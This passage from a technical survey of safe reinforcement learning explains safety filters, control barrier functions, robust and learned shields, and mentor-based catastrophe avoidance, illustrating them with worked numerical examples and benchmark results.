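Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the assumption of known probabilities strong, but note that most shielding methods make it. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget but replaces the model with a learned estimate of future cost, so the bound on expected cost during training depends on how accurate that estimate is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps a model but replaces each exact probability with a range estimated from samples.

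## Safety filters for continuous control

The shields described so far calculate a verdict or a risk for every state. That is impossible for a vehicle, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. Control engineers instead use safety filters, which check each proposed action with a formula or a short calculation and change it if necessary. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that these filters work independently of the policy, so the learner can use any algorithm.

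### Braking before a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at speed v and can decelerate at up to a. It needs at least v²/(2a) of distance to stop. The table shows what happens if the driver brakes at the last moment permitted for a = 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the real deceleration is only 4 m/s².

| Speed | Calculated stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Speed on hitting the wall |
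|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 112.5 m | 13.4 m/s |

The safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/(2a). If the model is correct, a vehicle in this set can stay in it by braking fully. Control theorists call such a set control invariant, and it plays the same role as the winning region of a discrete shield. A vehicle 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is outside the set, so its state is dangerous.

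A filter designed for 5 m/s² gives no warning on the wet road, because the weak braking shows only once the vehicle is braking. A filter designed for 4 m/s² would prevent the crash, but at 20 m/s it would start braking 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

### Control barrier functions

The vehicle's safety margin is b = d − v²/(2a), which is zero or more exactly when the vehicle is in the safe set. A control barrier function is a margin of this kind that the filter can keep from becoming negative. In discrete time, the next action must satisfy

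b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. A simple choice is α(r) = κr, with κ above 0 and at most 1. The margin may then lose at most a fraction κ of its current size in one step, so it can never fall below zero.

For example, suppose the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and the filter acts every 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance is 40 metres, so the margin is 10 metres.

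- With κ = 1, the next margin only has to be at least 0, and the vehicle may still accelerate at 3 m/s².
- With κ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 8, and the vehicle may coast but not accelerate.
- With κ = 0.1, the next margin must be at least 9, and the vehicle must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more.

A small κ makes the vehicle brake early and gently, while κ = 1 leaves the learner free until the last moment.

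The filter then finds the permitted action u closest to the learner's proposal by minimising ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the condition on b. With κ = 0.1, it replaces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², but leaves proposed braking at 4 m/s² unchanged.

With a single control, the filter only has to cut off the range of actions. With several, such as steering and braking, it has to solve a small optimisation problem. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition in continuous time, with h as the margin:

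∇h(x)ᵀ ( f(x) + g(x)u ) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f describes how the state x changes without any control input, and g describes the effect of the control. The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. Because the condition is linear in u, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic programme, which computers solve quickly. For the vehicle with α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ a(h/v − 1). In the example, the limit is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5, as before.

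A valid barrier function must leave at least one possible action in every safe state. The margin b meets this condition because full braking keeps it constant. Distance to the wall alone would not work, since a vehicle 1 metre from the wall at 20 m/s has a positive distance but cannot stop in time.

For more complicated systems, the hard part is finding a valid function, and the one found usually covers only part of the true safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can approximate the largest safe set by working backwards from the unsafe states on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10⁸ points for four state variables and 10²⁰ for ten. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit at about four variables.

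### Filters that plan a way out

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, require only a model and a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still in front of the wall. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. Search for plans of N steps that obey every limit and end in the known safe set.
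2. Choose the plan whose first action is closest to the learner's proposal.
3. Carry out that action and store the rest of the plan.
4. If no plan exists, carry out the next action of the last stored plan.

The filter leaves the learner's action unchanged if it can be the first step of such a plan. If the filter keeps failing to find a new plan, the old one stops the vehicle, and a simple controller then keeps the brakes on.

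The number of steps the filter plans ahead limits which actions it can approve. Braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes four seconds, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. A filter that planned only 20 steps ahead would limit the vehicle to about 10 m/s, however far away the wall was. A larger known safe set would allow the filter to approve more actions, as would a better manoeuvre. For example, if the obstacle is narrower than the road, the vehicle may be able to steer around it even when it is too close to stop.

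Planning online replaces the large advance calculation with a smaller one at every step. When the dynamics and limits are linear, this smaller calculation is again a quadratic programme, but with many more unknowns than in a barrier filter. When the dynamics are nonlinear, it is usually a harder problem, and the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of filter on a miniature remote-controlled car. The filter kept the car on the track during aggressive manoeuvres, both with a human driver and with a neural network trained to imitate a driver.

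A version that needs less computation simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The backup must obey every limit until it reaches the safe set, whereas SOOPER, which also relies on a fixed backup, compares expected cost with a budget. Yun and colleagues train the backup with reinforcement learning to reach the safe set quickly, then use barrier conditions to keep the learner where the backup still works. The filter simulates the trained backup from the current state, so nobody has to verify it. If the backup is poor, fewer simulations succeed and the filter becomes stricter, but it remains safe.

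In simulations of a robot keeping to its lane and a quadrotor with ten state variables flying through a loop, the method committed no violations and earned more reward than the alternatives. The guarantee requires deterministic, exactly known dynamics, a verified safe set for the backup to reach, and a controller that acts often enough to prevent violations between decisions.

### Replacement, projection and masking

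Choosing the nearest safe action is called projection. Krasowski and colleagues compare it with replacement and masking, the two methods that discrete shields use. Suppose the vehicle's acceleration can range from −5 to 3 m/s² and the filter permits −5 to −2.5:

| Method | Proposal of 2 becomes | Proposal of −4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fixed emergency action | −5 | −4 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Any value from −5 to −2.5 | −4 |
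| Projection | −2.5 | −4 |
| Masking by rescaling | −2.8 | −4.7 |

Krasowski and colleagues found no existing way to mask continuous actions, so they shrank the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range. This rescaling also changes proposed actions that were already safe. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it doesn't apply to cases like this vehicle.

### The benchmark

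Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and stabilising a quadrotor, which has six and moves in a vertical plane. They disturbed the quadrotor at random, within known bounds. They trained five algorithm variants on each task with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the methods used the same precomputed safe set, so any differences came from how they corrected actions.

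No filtered agent violated the constraints. Without a filter, three of the five algorithm variants had violation rates of about 95% on the quadrotor after training. The table shows the average quadrotor reward for three variants, and values closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of actions the filter changed.

| Algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
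|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

Averaged over all five variants, replacement earned the most reward and changed the fewest actions, but results differed widely between variants. Masking was best with TD3, and projection did better than random replacement with the continuous version of PPO. Discrete PPO learned a safe policy without any filter, although the unfiltered agents violated constraints during training.

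These results are weak evidence about larger systems. Both tasks involve keeping a simple machine near a fixed position, and the method of computing safe actions was too slow for systems with many more variables. The disturbances also stayed within the range the filter was designed for, so the benchmark doesn't test the filter with an incorrect model.

### How filtering affects learning

Projection can hide useful information from the learner. In the vehicle example, proposals of −2, 0 and 3 m/s² all become −2.5, so they receive the same reward, even though −2 was nearly acceptable and 3 was not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

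They compare two ways of training with projection. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner only observes the results of the corrected actions. The other makes the filter the last layer of the policy network, so gradients pass through it during training. Aliasing is more harmful in the second case, because small changes to an unsafe proposal may not change the corrected action at all, which leaves no gradient for improving the policy.

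A common remedy is to penalise the learner in proportion to the size of the filter's correction. If the filter changes proposals of −2 and 3 to −2.5, for example, the penalties would be 0.5 and 5.5, which encourages the learner to move towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues developed a similar penalty for filters inside the policy. With this penalty, those filters matched or outperformed an improved version of filters outside the policy on a range of tasks.

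Penalties also helped in the Krasowski benchmark. With continuous PPO and random replacement on the quadrotor, a constant penalty for each replacement reduced the share of replaced actions from 23% to 10% and improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Recording the replacement action as if the learner had chosen it increased the share to 86% and lowered the reward to −0.43. PPO assumes its training data come from its current policy, but the replacement actions do not.

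On average, filtered agents learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, and performed better early in training. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller is already available. Small numerical errors sometimes left their optimiser without a solution. Projection also chooses the nearest safe action, which lies at the edge of what is permitted, so several corrections in a row can leave the agent with very few safe actions.

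### Learning the barrier together with the policy

All these filters need a model before learning starts. Zhao and colleagues describe a partial exception, RL-CBF, in which an engineer supplies an approximate model and a Gaussian process learns the rest. Its guarantee holds only if the approximate model has the right form and the Gaussian process gives reliable error ranges.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start without a model. Their algorithm, KBSE, learns a policy and a barrier function B at the same time. This barrier works the other way round, with low values at the start and high values in unsafe states. It is never negative and must satisfy three conditions:

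- B is at most η in the starting state.
- B is at least ν in every unsafe state, where ν is greater than η.
- From any state, the policy raises B by at most c per step on average.

The average value of B after T steps is then at most η + cT, and the probability of entering an unsafe state within those steps is at most

(η + cT) / ν.

With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 1,000, the limit is 15% when c = 0.0001, but it exceeds 100% and is therefore useless when c = 0.001.

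KBSE estimates how B changes by averaging over recorded transitions from similar states and actions, using a kernel to measure similarity. It adds an allowance for error that shrinks with more samples. When the robot is in an unsafe state, KBSE fits a simple linear model to recent transitions and looks for the nearest action that should lower B to ν or less, but this correction cannot prevent the first violation because it happens afterward.

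| Simulated robot | State variables | Training steps | Violations in training | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 57% |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 97% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 73% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 87% |

The final policies did much better than these guarantees suggest. In tests, they had no safety cost on five of seven tasks. On the ant task, KBSE scored about 5,820 points, while the best of four standard algorithms scored 1,404 and incurred safety costs.

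The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are regular enough for the chosen kernel to represent, which nobody can check without knowing something about the dynamics. It also assumes that samples from stored experience are independent, although the robot's successive states are closely related.

The published check also appears weaker than the theorem requires. The third condition must hold for the learned policy, but the check only tests whether some suitable action exists. The formula for c also uses the smallest value over all states, but a limit that holds in every state must use the largest.

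In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) also learn the dynamics and barrier functions together, but use them to plan several steps ahead. They bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time, and their method outperformed the alternatives in simulation.

### What the filters assume

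A strict guarantee requires a limit on every disturbance. For example, if road conditions can reduce a car's braking deceleration to 4 m/s² but no lower, a filter can plan for 4 m/s². If the deceleration could be arbitrarily low, no stopping distance would be safe. As with a discrete shield, the model must also allow for everything else the real system can do.

Even small errors in the model can make a predictive filter fail, because the vehicle may end up in a state from which no plan satisfies all the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that always has a solution. Its solution may violate the filter's limits, but it steers the vehicle back towards states where the original filter works. Recovery is still subject to physical limits, such as the stopping distance on a wet road.

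The filter also needs accurate measurements. Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 m/s but its speedometer shows 19. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 36.1 metres instead of 40. If the vehicle starts braking at that distance, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. To prevent this, the filter has to use the highest speed and shortest distance consistent with the sensors' possible errors.

The known safe set must remain safe as long as the vehicle stays in it. Standing still is safe in front of a wall but may not be on a motorway, where another car could hit the vehicle from behind. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement in such cases, so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations. They know of no simple way to include moving obstacles in a predictive filter while keeping its guarantee.

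Finally, the filter must finish its calculation in time. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 2 metres during a 0.1-second delay, and if it had no margin left, it would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the solver is late, a predictive filter can follow its stored plan, but a barrier filter has no such plan and needs a separate emergency action, such as full braking.

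## Learning a shield from data

A shield needs the transition probabilities, a list of unsafe states and the agent's current state. Engineers normally supply the first two, and sensors report the third. Researchers have found ways to build a shield when any one of these is missing, but most methods still need the other two. For example, a method that learns the probabilities from data usually still needs someone to list the unsafe states.

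### Shielding against the worst case

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with unknown probabilities. Their 2026 method builds a shield in five steps:

1. In a simulator, take every action many times in every state and record which state follows.
2. For each transition, calculate a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true probability.
3. Combine the ranges into a robust MDP, which contains every set of transition probabilities that fits them.
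4. For each state, calculate the risk of harm if the agent acts as safely as possible but the probabilities are the worst that the ranges allow.
5. Use these risks in a shield with violation budgets, which limits the total probability of harm.

In step 4, the probabilities of an action's possible results must still add up to 1. Suppose an action leads to firm ground, to a narrow ledge or straight to a fall:

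| Next state | Risk from there | Estimated probability | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ledge | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Fall | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the worst case, the fall has the highest probability in its range, 0.06. The ledge then has a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.15, because the probability of firm ground must be at least 0.80. The action's risk is 0.06 + 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.09, compared with less than 0.04 under the estimated probabilities.

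If every range contains the true probability, the real risk cannot be higher than the calculated risk, so every policy the shield allows is safe in the real environment during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under some further conditions, that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as the number of samples grows.

### When nobody has seen a crash

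The method uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out a probability if it would produce a count as low as the observed one, or as high, less than 2.5% of the time. If an action has caused no crash in n attempts, the upper limit q on its crash probability therefore satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

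| Attempts without a crash | Estimated risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 31% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.37% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.018% |

A one-sided limit would be a little lower, about 3% after 100 attempts, because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

Each of these limits applies to a single transition. To be 95% confident about all the ranges at once, the method divides the permitted 5% error among all the transitions. One test environment is a grid with 225 states and five actions, so there are 253,125 conceivable transitions. If each gets an equal share of the error, the upper limit after 100 attempts rises from 3.6% to 15%, and it takes about 440 attempts to bring it back to 3.6%. The correction is still practical because the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

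### Transitions that never appear in the samples

The upper limit on a transition's probability shrinks with more data but never reaches zero, so samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If the ranges allow even a tiny chance of jumping to a bomb from every square of the grid, then in the worst case the agent will almost certainly land on one eventually, and no shield can satisfy the specification over an unlimited time.

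Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by adding one of two assumptions. The simpler one is that we know the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Any transition missing from the graph then has probability exactly zero.

The alternative is to know a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. If the lower limits on the probabilities of an action's observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other transition is possible. Suppose p_min is 5% and an action has led to the same state every time. After 72 attempts, the lower limit for that transition exceeds 95%, so the action has no other result. With the correction for 253,125 transitions, this takes 315 attempts.

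Either assumption can cause the method to miss a danger. If a robot falls once in 1,000 attempts but p_min is 5%, the method may treat falling as impossible. More samples would probably reveal the mistake, but the method gives no signal that they are needed.

### Point estimates are less safe

A shield could also use the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose the parcel robot practises on a simulated landing where it falls on 2% of crossings, and it may fall on at most 5% of days. After ten practice crossings, there is an 82% chance that it has not fallen. If it has not, a shield built from point estimates would estimate the risk as zero and let the robot cross on every trip, so the robot would fall on 18% of days.

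A robust shield would assume a risk of 31% and block even one certain crossing a day. After 100 crossings without a fall, it would allow one crossing a day. After 10,000 crossings with 200 falls, the upper limit on the risk is about 2.3%, and the robot may cross twice a day, the same as if the true probability were known.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on two variants each of a media streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95%. The shield built from point estimates often allowed high rewards, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met the limit in every test where the program could compute them. Their rewards were lower with few samples and approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as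 the samples increased.

With too few samples, there was sometimes no robust shield. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors, the ranges were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the limit in the worst case. When the transition graph also had to be learned from data, the shields needed a minimum number of samples before they could start.

The experiments are only a rough check of the guarantee. Four of the six environments allowed a violation in up to half of episodes, and each measurement of safety used 15 episodes with three random seeds. In ordinary Pac-Man, where the limit was 5%, an agent that was caught in 10% of episodes would survive 15 in a row about a fifth of the time.

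### Where the dangerous samples come from

Measuring how often an action causes a crash requires taking that action, which the shield is supposed to prevent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. The simulator must be able to start from any state, and taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair in the gridworld requires about 22 million steps. But the simulator only has to represent what matters for safety. For Pac-Man, it needs 4,624 combinations of positions and directions and can ignore the roughly 268 million possible arrangements of coins.

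A simulator is easier to supply than a table of probabilities, because many simulators can generate outcomes even when nobody can write down their probabilities. But the confidence intervals apply to the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones, for example if the simulated floor is less slippery.

A shield can also be learned from recorded data. Galesloot and colleagues build their robust shield from data on a baseline policy's past behavior, so learning it causes no new crashes. However, the data contain little evidence about actions that the baseline rarely took.

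The upper limit also depends on the choice of interval. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than Clopper-Pearson but gives an interval that is no narrower for rare events, even though they vary less. After 100 attempts without a crash, the 95% upper limit for a single transition would be about 14% with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 3.6% with Clopper-Pearson.

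### Updating the shield during learning

Without a simulator or a suitable dataset, the agent has to collect the data itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm for this case. The algorithm is given the transition graph, estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and, in most of the experiments, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

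A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to improve the shield. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. The true risk may be 12%, but the agent never tries the action, so the estimate doesn't improve. The algorithm therefore ignores the shield and chooses a random action on 5% of steps, which leaves about five actions unprotected in a 100-step episode. With random actions restricted to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

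An optimistic shield, which uses the 10% figure for the same action, is another way to gather data. It allows unfamiliar actions until experience shows that they are dangerous, so harm may have to occur before the shield blocks them.

Even a robust shield may offer little protection at the start. With no data, every action looks unsafe, so the shield falls back on allowing all actions nearly as safe as the safest one. It therefore blocks no actions if they all look equally unsafe.

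The results were mixed. In one task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in. The final policies compared as follows:

| Shield | Reward | Episodes ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive | 8.3 | 3.9% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

In an aircraft task, however, the agent with the adaptive shield came too close to another plane in about 8% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield rarely found an action below the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback. It also tended to keep the agent on the first tolerable route, because frequent visits had narrowed the ranges on that route, while a safer but less familiar one still looked dangerous.

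These experiments mainly updated the ranges with a method that has no statistical guarantee. The version with a guarantee needed more data and in some cases never became precise enough to be useful.

### ProSh and its backup critic

ProSh, a 2025 algorithm by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, replaces the model with a neural network called the backup critic. This network predicts the total cost of taking an action and then acting as safely as possible. The shield compares these predictions with the remaining cost budget.

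Suppose the budget is 3, the agent's proposed action has a predicted cost of 5 and the safest action has a predicted cost of 1. If we ignore discounting, ProSh takes each action with probability one half, so that the average predicted cost is 3. If the proposed action's true cost is 9, the average is actually 5, and the agent exceeds its budget without any warning.

The safety theorem takes such errors into account. If the critic's prediction is never wrong by more than Δ for any state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

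d + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where d is the budget, provided that by the critic's own estimate the budget is large enough to begin with. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which would double a budget of 10. Since Δ is the largest error anywhere, a critic that is accurate almost everywhere can still have a useless bound. At the start of training, the critic has learned nothing and Δ may be very large.

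To improve the predictions where they matter, ProSh sometimes lets the learner act for part of an episode and then hands over to a backup policy, which it trains alongside the learner. This provides data on how much cost the backup policy incurs when recovering from the situations the learner gets into.

In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept average costs within or close to the limit and was much safer than most of the other algorithms. In two tasks that involved driving in a circle, it met the limit only after an initial period. For future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a safety margin that changes with the critic's accuracy. Setting this margin would require a reliable estimate of the critic's error, which is hard to get for dangers the algorithm has not yet encountered.

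### Repairing a false assumption

More data about probabilities will not help if the model rules out something that can happen. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents RepairRL, a method for shields whose assumptions turn out to be false.

Its main example is a mine pump that must run after the water rises, to prevent flooding, and stay off after a sensor detects methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no action to permit.

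When RepairRL detects a violation of the assumptions, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what happened. If no shield can enforce the original rules under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the rules too. In the mine, the new rule is that the pump must run after high water unless there is methane. An engineer can read the new specification and see what changed.

In the pump test, the agent with the repaired shield complied with the new specification in every evaluation run. Two standard constrained algorithms learned to satisfy the original rules during training but complied in only about 1% of runs once the assumption failed. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also complied in every run, but it earned less reward than the shielded agent (−1,018 versus −765).

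The agent's 100% score measures compliance with the repaired rules. Those rules now keep the pump off during a methane leak, so the mine could flood while the agent still scores 100%. The compromise is sensible, but the mine's operators should decide whether flooding is better than risking an explosion. The method also repairs the rules only after an assumption has failed, so the system must be able to survive the first failure.

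### When the unsafe states are unknown

All the methods so far rely on someone to specify what counts as harm. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. The agent must stay in states whose safety value is at least h, and it can take noisy measurements of that value in the states it visits.

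Their algorithm, SafeMDP, begins in a small set of states known to be safe and extends it gradually. It assumes that the safety value changes smoothly, by no more than L per unit of distance. If l(s) is the lower confidence limit in a state s, another state s′ is safe whenever

l(s) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose h is 0, L is 2 per metre and the value at the agent's position is at least 6. Every state within 3 metres must then be safe, even if the agent has never visited it. The agent can take new measurements at the edge of this area and extend it again.

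Smoothness gives the agent information about an action before it tries it, which the agent lacks in the Heaven or Hell problem. This works only if L is right. If the value could actually fall by 4 per metre, a state 3 metres away might have a value of −6. The agent also needs a measurement that gets worse as it approaches the danger, such as the steepness of a slope, because a sensor that reports only "crashed" or "not crashed" gives no warning.

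SafeMDP adds a state to the area the agent may visit only after checking that the agent can safely reach the state and return. It then measures states whose safety value is uncertain and whose measurement could enlarge the safe area. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold corresponded to a slope of 25 degrees. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering a crater from which the rover could not have returned. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored slopes attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge.

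In the rover experiment, the researchers used narrower confidence ranges than the theorem requires, and they had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration. They used the smoothness limit L only to decide where to measure next, and relied on the statistical model's own smoothness assumption to determine which moves were safe.

### When the agent cannot see its state

A robot's sensors may be too poor to distinguish a harmless corridor from the area next to a staircase. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) handles this by tracking every state the agent might be in. After each action, the program lists all the states that could follow and removes those that don't fit the new observation.

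The shield allows an action only if the agent can still guarantee safety from every state that remains on the list. A different safe action for each state is not enough. If the robot must turn left in one possible state and right in another, no action is safe in both, so the shield must keep it out of that situation.

Like other classical shields, this one needs the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. If the shield only has to keep the agent away from unsafe states, the graph can include transitions that don't exist, as long as it includes all the real ones. If the shield must also ensure that the agent can still reach a goal, the graph has to be exact.

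Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on six tasks. In some runs, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation:

| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

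An agent can thus learn much of the shield's caution, but only if the shield disappears slowly, and even then some violations remain.

The main obstacle is the number of possible lists of states, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n states, so even 20 states give more than a million. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into overlapping parts and computes a shield for each. The agent may then take only actions that all of these shields allow. For a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the separate shields took 1,605 seconds.

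The paper describes the method as handling environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its table of computing times shows a smaller gain in the number of states. In a task where the agent must intercept a robot, the largest solvable version grew from 9,690 to 49,235 states.

The graph must still be correct even if the environment is divided. If the graph omits a transition that can occur, the program may rule out the agent's true state, and the shield will then allow actions that are safe only in other states.

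## Asking a mentor instead of knowing the dangers

Most methods for learning a shield still need someone to list the unsafe states. A learner doesn't need this list if it can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current state. The mentor is a baseline policy that the learner sees one state at a time, so nobody has to write down the whole policy. A surgeon could supervise a surgical robot this way without being able to list the dangerous situations in advance.

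### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, begins with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe (any irreparable harm). At each step, the agent observes a state and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the action the mentor gives. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

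The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, on the same sequence of states. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02.

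Most learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink towards zero, which is too weak here. An agent that makes 100 errors in 10,000 steps has an error rate of 1%, but if each error carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent avoids catastrophe only 37% of the time. The total regret therefore has to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the number of questions it asks the mentor has to grow more slowly than T.

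### Ask constantly or fail

In general, no algorithm can meet both requirements. Suppose the state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The mentor always picks the safe action.

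The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It makes around 450,000 errors with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The sections can't be too narrow. With a million sections instead of 10,000, the risk would never exceed 1 in 2 million per step, and the agent would survive more than 60% of the time even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore uses more sections than the agent has questions but fewer than there are steps. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, such a number of sections always exists for large T, and the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

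### What makes the problem solvable

The example is hopeless because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the rule might be "slow down within c metres of the stairs", where c is unknown. For a single state, some values of c make the robot slow down and others don't. For two states, no value of c makes the robot slow down at the farther one but not at the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows with T.

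A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are partly random, so that no small region is too likely. If an adversary can choose each state after seeing what the agent has done, the paper's guarantee relies on a finite Littlestone dimension. This condition is stricter, and even the rule about the stairs fails it when c can be any number. The problem is still solvable for some classes that fail it, but the paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary.

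The second assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. If μ(s, a) is the payoff for action a in state s, and π^m(s) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

If the agent is in state s but uses the mentor's answer for s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent doesn't need to know L.

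The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's actions with few errors. To limit the harm from each error, the agent asks the mentor whenever the nearest state in which the mentor chose the predicted action is more than ε away. The total added risk is then at most L × ε × the number of errors.

### Six decisions near a staircase

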